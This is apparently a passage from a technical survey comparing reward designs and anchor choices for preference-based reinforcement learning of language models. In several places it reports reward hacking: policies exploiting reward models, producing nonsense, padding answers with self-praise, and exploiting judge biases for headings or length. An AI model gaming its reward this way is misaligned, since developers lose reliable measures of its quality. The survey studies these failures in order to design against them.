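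The log reward is a concave function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality the erratic policy's average log reward is at most the log reward of a sure score of 0.5. That is less than the log reward of a sure score of 1, so the steady policy does better in this example whatever the anchor. The anchor can still matter if the erratic policy has the higher average score. If its responses score 5 or −1, the steady policy has the higher average log reward with an anchor at 0 (−0.31 against −0.66), but the erratic policy does with an anchor at 10 (−8.00 against −9.00).

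Seeking risk can be right when users will see only the best of several samples, because a policy that is occasionally excellent then serves them better than a consistent one. Balashankar and colleagues trained policies for this case on $e^{10q}$, which rises steeply at the top, where $q$ is a response's quantile among the base policy's responses. When both policies returned the best of four samples, the trained policy's win rate over the base policy was up to 3% higher than that of the best rival method for helpful dialogue, and up to 8% higher for summaries. Balashankar and colleagues also used a reward that falls steeply at the bottom to defend against attackers who retry a prompt until it produces something harmful, and gained up to 5%.

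### Win rate as the objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put these rewards into one objective. If $\mu$ is a distribution over anchors and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; a \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ a)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives ordinary RLHF if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Setting it to the identity gives the average win rate, and setting it to the logarithm gives the log reward.

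One argument for using the win rate as the reward is that it is bounded, which keeps the KL penalty effective. Suppose there are two responses, and judges always prefer the first. If the reward is the log-odds of preference, the first response's advantage is infinite, so the best policy never gives the second, however large $\beta$ is. If the reward is instead the win rate against anchors drawn equally from both responses, they score 3/4 and 1/4. When the base policy gives both equally often, the best policy then gives the first with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. This is 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 99% for $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the base policy.

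Unanimous records are common in small datasets. A response that judges prefer 80% of the time has about an even chance of winning all of its first three comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF partly avoids the problem because real reward models underfit, and so give finite scores to undefeated responses. DPO has no separate reward model, and in their simulations with three options it learned to always choose the undefeated option at every penalty weight they tried. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), pushes the log-ratio between winner and loser towards a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$, and its policy stayed close to the base policy when the penalty was strong.

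Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, for any anchor and any strictly increasing $\Psi$. The choice of $\Psi$ and anchor matters because of the penalty, and because real policies can't pick the best response to every prompt.

Even with a penalty, the probability and log rewards can be nearly equivalent. If the anchors are the base policy's own responses and the higher score always wins, the probability reward is the response's quantile $q$ among them, and the log reward is $\ln q$. With $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, the log reward multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to $q^{n-1}$, just as best-of-$n$ selection does. Best-of-four beats the base policy 80.0% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.64. Training on the probability reward gives a win rate of 80.4% at the same divergence,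 which is the highest any policy can achieve there.

In practice, the training algorithm falls well short of these ideal policies. Zhang and Ranganath compared the three rewards by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with PPO on two sets of conversations. The anchor for each prompt was a response sampled from the starting model. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1 with each of three sources of preference probabilities: a reward model, a pairwise judge, and the judge that scored the final policies. The table gives the average win rate over the starting model across these twelve settings.

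| Reward | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | OpenAssistant data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score or log-odds | 57% | 56% |
| Probability | 62% | 57% |
| Log | 46% | 60% |

The log reward came last on one dataset and first on the other. Win rates for individual settings ranged from 34% to 70%, and a run's training loss predicted its win rate much better than its reward function did. Training directly on the final judge's probabilities didn't help. Optimisation failures seem to have affected the results more than any difference between the ideal policies did.

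Zhang and Ranganath also show that some training losses can improve while the win rate falls. DPO's loss, for example, depends only on the pairs in its dataset, so a policy can rank those pairs better while shifting probability towards bad responses that appear in none of them. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) by its measured win rate.

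### Beating one opponent when preferences are cyclic

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With A as the anchor and no penalty, the best policy always gives C, which beats A 60% of the time but loses to B 60% of the time. With B as the anchor, the best policy always gives A, which loses to C. Both policies have the highest possible win rate against their own anchor, but lose to a policy that training could have found with a different anchor.

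Munos and colleagues propose a different aim, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the judges' preferences decide the winner. In the symmetric cycle, it gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons with any opponent. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring response beats all the others, so the game leads to the same policy as maximising the score.

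Procaccia and colleagues describe a population that prefers $a$ to $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ to $c$ 64% and $c$ to $a$ 55%. The equilibrium gives $a$ and $c$ a probability of 42% each and $b$ 15%, whereas ranking by average win rate puts $c$ last. The equilibrium is also unaffected by near-copies. If we add a second copy of $c$, the two copies share its 42%, and $a$ and $b$ keep their probabilities.

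A KL penalty weakens this protection, because the base policy's habits count again. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) studies the game with this penalty, whose equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

The equilibrium policy is the best policy under the probability reward when it is itself the anchor. Finding it takes an iterative method. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes two such methods from earlier work. One averages the policies produced by self-play, and in the other the latest policy approaches the equilibrium.

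The equilibrium's guarantee can mean a lower win rate against a particular mix of opponents. Against opponents drawn equally from $a$, $b$ and $c$, the equilibrium wins 50% of the time, while always giving $a$ would win 53%. A developer who knows which opponents matter might reasonably prefer always giving $a$. Zhang and Ranganath also question whether one policy's gain should have to be another's loss. This property follows from using plain win rates, and a game played for the logarithm of the win probability doesn't have it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) instead changes the game by adjusting the preferences for risk.

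### Training a policy to be better than the anchor

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived the log reward from the goal of training a policy to produce only the base policy's good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given that it is good is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)}$, so the two distributions match if $u(y) = \ln P(\text{good} \mid y)$. Defining "good" as "preferred to the anchor" gives the log reward.

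With $\beta = 1$ we could sample from this policy without training by drawing a response from the base policy, having a judge compare it with the anchor, and keeping it only if it wins. In the running example with equal base probabilities, this returns C 44% of the time if A is the anchor and 75% if C is. With $\beta = 1/2$, a response would have to win two independent comparisons in a row.

Fine-tuning on preferred responses has nearly the same aim. If the base policy wrote both responses in every pair, this method imitates its responses in proportion to how often they win. Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect imitation would give a win rate over the base policy of 0.5 plus twice the variance of the responses' average win rates, so there is nothing to gain if the responses are all equally good. For A, B and C, the win rate would be 0.59, although always giving C would reach 0.78.

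Wang and colleagues' main practical argument is that the raw reward puts too much weight on small differences between very good responses. Suppose one response beats the anchor 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward upweights the second by a factor of 10 relative to the first, while training on the log reward upweights it by a factor of 1.01. If the anchor is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

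The anchor determines where further improvement starts to add little reward. One more point of raw score adds about $1 - p$ to the log reward, so the log reward is almost linear for responses far below the anchor and almost flat for those far above it. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted an anchor that was good but within the policy's reach. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". Canned refusals aren't helpful, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples per prompt.

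They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying the KL penalty weight to compare policies at the same KL divergence. A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, neither of which had supplied the training reward, judged the results. According to both judges, policies trained on the log reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every divergence. The log-reward policies produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which the reward model overrated.

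The log reward can also combine goals. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good in both respects is the product of two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of two log rewards. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats each anchor 90% of the time with one that beats the first 45% of the time and the second 99%. The sum of raw rewards is the same for both, because the second response's high reward on one goal offsets its low reward on the other. The sum of log rewards favours the first response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects ($0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, compared with $0.45 \times 0.99 \approx 0.45$).

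Training on the sum of the log rewards produced policies that beat the base policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than even the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The sum also worked better for choosing the best of up to 191 samples, which involves no training, so training failures can't explain that result. The anchors act like weights, because a lower anchor for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner and the policy then concentrates on harmlessness.

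Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. Subtracting the anchor's score without the log-sigmoid only changes the offset, and it made no difference. Without an anchor, a prompt's arbitrary offset determines where the log-sigmoid bends. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores did worse than using the raw reward.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues use the probability reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). They average a response's probability of beating each of ten responses that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared PAR with the raw reward and seven alternatives. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's responses against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a win rate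 of 50% means no change. The table gives the length-corrected win rates for the methods that reshape the reward.

| Reward | Uses an anchor | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | None | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | No | None | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | No | Both ends, moving | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | No | Both ends | 67.0% |
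| Log reward, 85th-percentile anchor | Yes | Upper end only | 47.6% |
| PAR | Yes | Both ends | 70.8% |

The other three methods change the reward model. Averaging the weights of five reward models scored 60.7%, and the other two methods scored zero. With the raw reward, the policy learned to exploit the reward model so thoroughly that it answered a request for presentation slides with nonsense about "celestial gardens" and silicon.

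A win rate of 0.1% depends as much on when training stopped as on the reward. The policy trained on the raw reward improved at first and collapsed later, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. In a second pass through the data, the win rates for the rescaled reward and the averaged reward model fell, while PAR's held steady.

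Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models and several training algorithms. PAR helped most with PPO and A2C, both of which train a value function. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the raw reward's win rate fell to 40%, while PAR's stayed near 74%. The differences were smaller under GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw reward's win rate fell from 68% to 52%, while PAR ended at 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% to 81%. DPO reached 74% on the Llama model.

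They attribute the pattern to the value function, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. They also prove that keeping rewards below 1 in absolute value keeps the variance of the total discounted reward below $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per token. With their $\gamma$ of 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem can't explain much on its own. GRPO has no value function, but its advantages also stay the same when all the rewards are scaled down by the same factor, which could equally explain why PAR matters less there.

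### Why the studies disagree about the log reward

The log reward beat the raw reward at every KL divergence in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments it left the policy slightly worse than the starting model. The second result is weaker evidence against the log reward than it seems, because it depends on a correction for response length. The policy won 53.8% of the time before the correction, which lowered its win rate because its responses were 73% longer than the starting model's. It also scored higher than the starting model on MT-Bench, another test of chatbots (4.82 to 4.56 out of 10, with PAR at 5.06).

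Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the base policy, whereas Fu and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 0.005 and compared policies after equal amounts of training. A fixed weight favours rewards with a small range. If raw scores span 20 points, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 has the same effect on the best policy as raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the raw reward's win rate. A stronger effective penalty may therefore explain some of PAR's lead and some of the rescaled reward's.

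The log reward gets less of this protection. Its anchor is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so most of that model's responses fall below it, where the log reward is nearly as steep as the raw reward. The log reward also has no lower bound, so terrible responses can give PPO's value function large negative numbers to predict. PAR's slope never exceeds a quarter of the raw reward's. Far above their anchors, the two level off at almost the same rate, but the log reward starts to level off at a higher score because its anchor is higher. The experiments also used different models, data and judges, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

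### The anchor or the bound?

PAR combines an anchor with a bounded reward. A sigmoid of the raw score, which is bounded but has no anchor, did much worse than PAR, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the log-sigmoid needs an anchor. But a single anchor response worked about as well as ten, so a rough estimate of where a prompt's scores lie seems to be enough. In these experiments, the anchor puts the bend of the curve in a sensible place for each prompt.

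Limiting the reward helps even without an anchor. A fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced exploitation of the reward model, and the rescaled reward came within 4 points of PAR. Clipping around the running mean failed, perhaps because the limits rose with the policy's scores. A bounded reward can still favour higher scores when the lead over the anchor is already large. At a penalty weight of 0.005, raising a response's lead from 5 points to 6 adds only 0.004 to its win probability, but the best policy still favours the better response by a factor of 2.3.

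A bounded reward can also stall training. *SHIFT* (2026) trains video generators on the outputs of binary classifiers, with no anchor. Passing these outputs through a sigmoid pushed the rewards so close to 0 or 1 that the advantages within a group almost vanished, and training stalled. Using the raw outputs and clipping the advantages worked. The method subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. Dividing would have enlarged the small differences that the sigmoid left.

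Zhang and Ranganath's experiments also test PAR, because their probability reward is PAR with one anchor when a reward model supplies the probabilities. The probability reward had a lower win rate than the raw reward in six of eight settings, across two datasets and four penalty weights. Their runs may have been too short for the raw reward to collapse, or PAR's benefit may depend on the model and the training set-up.

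Balashankar and colleagues' quantile reward is also bounded and anchored. PPO training with this reward gave higher win rates than training with the raw reward at the same KL divergence, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO did about as well without needing 100 anchor responses per prompt in advance.

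## Fixed, moving and multiple anchors during training

Unlike the models on a leaderboard, a policy improves during training, so an anchor that suits it at the start can be far too weak by the end. With a fixed anchor, a win rate of 70% means the same thing throughout training, but the score saturates once the policy nearly always wins. Drawing the anchor from the current policy keeps the contest even, but two responses from the same policy are equally likely to win, so the average win rate is 50% whether the policy is terrible or excellent.

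The table compares the two choices. It assumes that each of eight responses to a prompt beats the fixed anchor independently with the same probability, and that the judge reports only wins and losses. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight verdicts agree.

| Policy's lead over the fixed anchor | Win rate against the fixed anchor | Groups with eight identical verdicts | Win rate against the current policy |
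|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 50% |

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores responses by tournaments within each group, so it doesn't use the reward curve to judge whether training has converged. It uses the curve only to check that the reward computation is working, and measures progress on a separate benchmark.

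The policy update doesn't require scores to keep the same meaning throughout training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. A developer can therefore train against a moving anchor and test saved versions of the policy against a fixed one. A good training anchor separates the responses in a group well, requires few comparisons and leaves the policy little to exploit.

### One fixed response per prompt

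In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO against one fixed anchor per prompt, a method they call Pairwise-RL. To get each anchor, they sampled $n$ responses from the base policy and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They call this anchor the "ground truth", although no expert wrote it. Choosing anchors this way avoids paying people to write answers, and the anchors resemble the responses that the judge compares with them.

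The judge is a language model trained on 261,760 human comparisons to answer yes or no when asked whether one response is better than another. Xu and colleagues ask it about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities that the new response is better. A copy of the anchor therefore scores exactly 0.5, even if the judge tends to favour whichever response comes first.

One of their experiments varies only the anchor. The table gives the trained policy's overall score for six of the eight anchors they tried. The middle two columns show each anchor's average position among the base policy's responses to a prompt, and how much that position varies from prompt to prompt. Both follow from the sampling alone, given the reward model's ranking.

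| Anchor | Average quantile | Standard deviation of the quantile | Policy's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 0.50 | 0.29 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 41.2 |

Stronger anchors gave better policies up to the best of 30. Xu and colleagues suspect that selecting from more than 30 samples picks responses that the reward model overrates. Surprisingly, the worst of five was a better anchor than a single sample. Their explanation is that its quality is more stable, whereas a single sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same win probability corresponds to different levels of quality on different prompts. The standard deviations fit this explanation, but the differences in score are small, and the single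 sample gave the highest coding score of all eight anchors.

During training, an anchor near the top of the base policy's range worked best, whereas the best anchor for ranking finished models came from the middle of the group. This makes sense if the policy is going to improve, because scores against an anchor that starts above the policy take longer to saturate.

Xu and colleagues also compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests, against 50.9 for PPO. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because the two methods also use different reward models. In tests on a smaller model, the pairwise judge was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on familiar kinds of data (69.5% against 65.8%).

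They see some saturation as useful. When the policy already beats the anchor easily on a prompt, the reward hardly changes, so training concentrates on prompts where the two are closely matched. This works in PPO as they use it, but GRPO would largely undo it, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small reward differences again.

### A value function that can't see the anchor

In Pairwise-RL, the reward that PPO's value function has to predict depends on an anchor that the policy is never given. A value function given only the prompt and the response so far can't account for how strong the anchor is.

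Xu and colleagues tried two solutions. The first shows the anchor to the value function. The second hides it and trains the value function on a new reward model $s$, which learns to imitate the pairwise judge by minimising

$$\big(p_a(y) - [s(y) - s(a)]\big)^2.$$

This target can't be met exactly as written, because a response has a 0.5 probability of beating itself, but its score minus itself is 0. The new model also has to score each response separately, while the judge is given both together. The value function that was given the anchor led to policies that scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher on five of six kinds of task and slightly lower on the sixth, following instructions.

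Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token about to be chosen. The anchor is chosen before the policy writes anything, so a baseline that uses it adds no bias. Xu and colleagues worry that giving the value function the anchor still biases training, because the value function then evaluates a different situation from the one in which the policy acts. PPO also uses the value function's later predictions to estimate the advantage, so errors in those predictions do cause bias, but giving it the anchor should make them smaller. GRPO avoids the problem because all the responses in a group are compared with the same anchor, and their mean reward already reflects its strength.

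### A random member of the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its anchor from the responses the policy has just written. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, picks one at random as the anchor and has a judge compare every other response with it. The judge writes criteria and a critique, then scores both responses from 0 to 10. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the anchor and −1 otherwise, with no further standardisation. A group of 16 needs 15 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take 120.

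Averaged over the choice of anchor, this rewards a response for its win rate against the current policy, as in self-play. But within a single group, almost every response gets −1 if the anchor is very good and +1 if it is very bad. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a prompt if the absolute value of the average advantage exceeds 0.6. For a group of 16, this removes any split more lopsided than 12 to 4. If the judge ranked the 16 responses perfectly and the anchor's tie with itself counted as −1, the filter would discard the group for 7 of the 16 possible anchors. A noisy judge would give less lopsided splits, so the filter would discard fewer groups.

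They say that the advantages have an expected value of zero, so they need no normalisation. That would be true if there were no ties, because the response and the anchor come from the same policy. But the rule gives −1 for a tie. If two responses tie with probability $t$, each wins with probability $(1-t)/2$, and the expected advantage is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t.$$

Exact ties may be rare when the judge gives decimal scores. But Jia and colleagues also tried asking the judge twice and giving +1 only if the response won both times. If the votes split on 20% of pairs, the expected advantage is −0.2.

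A constant shift like this cancels out of the expected gradient, but ties don't affect all responses equally. A response that resembles many others in its group ties more often, so the rule pushes the policy away from its most common answers. Scoring ties and split votes as 0 would restore the symmetry, and Jia and colleagues mention this as an option for split votes.

They had first considered using the best response from an earlier group as the anchor. They rejected this because the policy soon overtakes that response and then learns from comparisons with a weak one. Finding the best response would also have required a full ranking, which their judge doesn't provide directly.

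When training started from a model with no instruction training, Jia and colleagues' method scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, compared with 2.83 for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. GRPO scored higher on the public WritingBench, 8.87 to 8.29, although the model trained with it had begun to write gibberish. Jia and colleagues attribute this score to flaws in the benchmark. The GRPO model also added long passages praising its own work, averaging 417 in length compared with 58 for the other model.

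This comparison changes both the judge and the algorithm, so we can't attribute the improvement to the anchor. The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on creative writing only 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model, so a more accurate judge doesn't explain the improvement. It could come from comparing responses directly, from limiting the advantage to ±1 or from the filter. When both methods started from a model that already followed instructions, the gap shrank to 0.24 (3.93 against 3.69). In a human evaluation of 166 cases, the new method won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.18$).

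A follow-up, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison. It kept the random anchor but replaced the ±1 with a graded score, a weighted average of verdicts on several criteria. Policies trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks. Policies trained with the same judge model and principles, but with each response scored separately, averaged 69.4, and those trained with an ordinary reward model averaged 68.4. The first two figures suggest that comparing responses helps, but they don't show that a random member of the group is a better anchor than any other.

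### Greedy outputs and elimination tournaments

A random anchor is sometimes unusually good or bad. The policy's greedy output, produced by always picking the most probable next token, is a steadier choice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a common set-up in which the reward is the judge's probability of preferring a response over the current policy's greedy output. They found that this probability tends to collapse when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes it a poor reward even with a well-matched anchor.

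They count wins instead, either against the other responses in the group or against a small set of anchor responses. If the verdicts form a cycle, they ask the judge several times and choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The ranking A, B, C contradicts four votes, fewer than any other. Compared with the probability reward, counting wins raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3% and on Arena-Hard v2 from 8.0% to 11.2%. The two methods differ in both the opponents they use and how they turn verdicts into rewards.

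Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. They wanted to address a problem that arises when a judge scores responses separately. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike, and their scores fall into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. For one query, they had the judge score the same responses repeatedly. The scores of a single response varied about as much between rounds as the scores of different responses did within a round. The variation within a round includes the judge's noise, so little of it can have come from real differences in quality. GRPO then divides by the small spread of scores within a round, which magnifies the noise.

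The method compares each response with the greedy output and uses the results to seed a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, so that the best responses don't eliminate each other early. Responses are ranked by how far they get, then by average score if they tie. The method then converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1.

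The experiments tested several kinds of tournament with groups of eight on travel planning, which has five subtasks with 50 test queries each. The table gives the trained policies' win rates against a fixed set of plans written by stronger models. The column for the other four subtasks averages the published results.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Finding nearby places | Other four subtasks | All five |
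|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 29.7% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Greedy anchor only | 7 | 41.3% | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Greedy anchor, then knockout | 14 | 69.9% | 23.2% | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 66.3% | 24.5% | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the knockout ranks responses almost as accurately as comparing all pairs. Their evidence is indirect, because win rates after training don't show how many pairs each method ordered correctly. The knockout's advantage over the anchor alone comes entirely from one subtask. On the other four, the anchor alone did as well as comparing all pairs, with a quarter of the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that the anchor alone can't separate similar responses, but that should have lowered its win rate on every subtask.

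With groups of 16, the tournament method reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. But the judge's input for GRPO contained only the final answers, while for the tournament it also included the agent's reasoning and tool use.

Yang and colleagues ran tournaments without an anchor. They shuffled the eight responses, let the winners advance, repeated the tournament up to eight times and added up the points. They used the same training set-up for every method except for how verdicts were turned into rewards. After two passes through the data, the best of their ten tournament settings scored 55.1 on a research benchmark, compared with 50.6 for win rates over all pairs. The worst setting scored 46.0, and more repetitions didn't reliably help, so some of the best setting's lead is probably luck.

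### A ladder of fixed anchors

Several anchors of different quality can delay saturation. In *Tournament Style RL*, presented at ICML 2026, developers collect a small set of answers of varying quality and rank them before training. Each new response is compared with every answer in the set, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Because the set stays fixed, a given score means the same thing throughout training. Since it averages over several comparisons, the reward changes only slightly if one verdict is wrong.

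The table shows the effect under the Bradley-Terry model. Sensitivity is again the slope of the reward.

| Response's score | Win rate, one anchor at 0 | Sensitivity | Share won, anchors at 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.38 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.62 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.97 | 0.031 |

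The ladder is never as sensitive as a single well-matched anchor, because some of its anchors are always too weak or too strong. It stays useful over a much wider range, but it requires four comparisons per response and still saturates above its top anchor. Across four subjective tasks and two models, the method did better than existing approaches, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

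*RRPO* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of anchors, one positive and one negative. It trains a small part of a network to compare responses with the two sets, freezes that part, and rewards the policy's responses for how well they align with the positive set. These anchors work more like guides than opponents, since a copy of a positive anchor should earn a high score.

### Best, median and worst so far

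When an exact checker gives every answer in a group the same reward, Zhou and colleagues use several of the policy's own responses as anchors. As each response finishes, a judge compares its reasoning with that of the best, median and worst responses already finished, ranked by their win rates so far.

In a group of eight, the second response to finish has one opponent, the third has two and the other five have three each, which makes 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Only 43% of groups needed the judge, so the average was 7.7 comparisons per group.

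Raw win rates would be misleading here because the responses are compared with different opponents. Suppose response D has a score of 2 and has been compared with A and C, whose scores are 0 and 3. Its expected win rate is $(0.88 + 0.27)/2 = 0.58$. Response B, with a score of 1, has been compared only with A and has an expected win rate of 0.73. B is worse than D but has a higher expected win rate because its opponent was weaker on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength, with a penalty on large scores. They then rescale the scores so that the best response in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

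On six benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding, the trained policy averaged 53.9, compared with 46.3 for training with the checker alone. Comparing all pairs and using win rates gave 53.5. We can't infer from this small difference which opponents are best, because the two methods also turn verdicts into rewards differently. When the judge instead scored each response separately, again only in groups where the checker's rewards were equal, the average was 51.3.

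### Freezing or updating the ladder

*RankBuffer* (2026) directly compares fixed and changing anchors. For each prompt, it starts a ladder of anchors with four responses, taken either from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses, or from the policy's own first group. A judge reads the whole ladder and places each new response between two anchors, above them all, or below them all. If several responses land in the same place, a second call ranks them against each other. The reward depends only on a response's final rank in its group.

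The ladder changes as the policy improves. A response that beats the top anchor can become the new top, and one that falls below the bottom anchor can become the new bottom. If three or more responses fall between two neighboring anchors, the middle response becomes an anchor. Inner anchors with no responses near them are eventually removed. The table compares this method with freezing the ladder after the first of four passes through the data, using average scores on four benchmarks.

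| First anchors | Ladder frozen after the first pass | Ladder updated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar responses | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| The policy's own responses | 56.5 | 55.3 |

Updating the anchors helped with one set and hurt with the other. These differences may be mostly noise, since changing the number of starting anchors between two, four and seven moved the results by up to 1.9 points in no consistent direction. But the policy did surpass its first anchors. By the end of training with Nectar anchors, 82% of the anchors in the top tenth of the ladder were responses that had beaten the previous top anchor.

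Freezing the anchors may have done little harm because the judge ranks tied responses directly in a second call. If all eight responses beat the top anchor, the ladder can't separate them, but this ranking can. Removing the second call and giving tied responses the same reward lowered the average from 57.3 to 54.3.

### Cost and odd anchors

The table compares the number of judge calls each design needs for a group of eight responses, not counting repeats of a comparison in the other order. The figure for the updated ladder is an average from the runs that started with Nectar anchors. Each of its calls is longer because it includes several anchors at once.

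| Opponents | Comparisons or judge calls per group | As the policy improves |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed response | 8 | Saturates |
| Random member of the group | 7 | Stays informative |
| Greedy output, then knockout | 14 | Stays informative |
| Best, median and worst so far | 18 | Stays informative |
| Four fixed anchors | 32 | Saturates above the top anchor |
| Updated ladder, ties ranked directly | About 9 | Stays informative |
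| All pairs | 28 | Stays informative |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an unusually good or bad anchor shifts every response's log-odds equally, so its only harm is saturation. Real anchors can also distort the order of the responses. If an anchor gives the wrong tax deadline, the judge may prefer any response with the right date, largely regardless of its other qualities. Every response in the group is compared with the same anchor, so a larger group doesn't average the error out. A fixed anchor repeats the error each time the prompt comes up, while an anchor drawn at random from the group causes it only once. With four anchors scored separately, one odd anchor affects a quarter of the reward.

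### What the policy can exploit

The policy doesn't receive its anchor as input, but it can learn what the anchors have in common. If they all come from the base policy and rarely use headings, and the judge favors headings, then the policy can win comparisons on every prompt by adding headings. Sampling the anchors from the current policy removes this advantage once all its responses have headings.

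A moving anchor can make other kinds of exploitation worse. Suppose the judge's bias towards long responses is worth half a point per extra paragraph. Against a fixed anchor of equal quality, the first extra paragraph raises the win probability by 0.12, the fifth by 0.04 and the twentieth by almost nothing. If the anchor's responses lengthen along with the policy's, writing one more paragraph than the anchor always raises the win probability by 0.12, so responses can keep getting longer. The average win rate stays at 50% and doesn't reveal the problem. With a fixed anchor, the win rate would rise suspiciously, although dividing by the group's standard deviation could preserve the incentive to write longer responses there too.

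Testing the finished policy with the same judge can't reveal such a bias. *RankBuffer* uses one model both to train the policy and to judge it on all four benchmarks, so its scores could partly reflect the policy exploiting that judge. The Open Rubric System adds rewards for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. These rewards don't depend on an opponent, so a response that breaks the limit loses the same number of points even if every other response in the group breaks it too.

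## Calibration and drift of the scores

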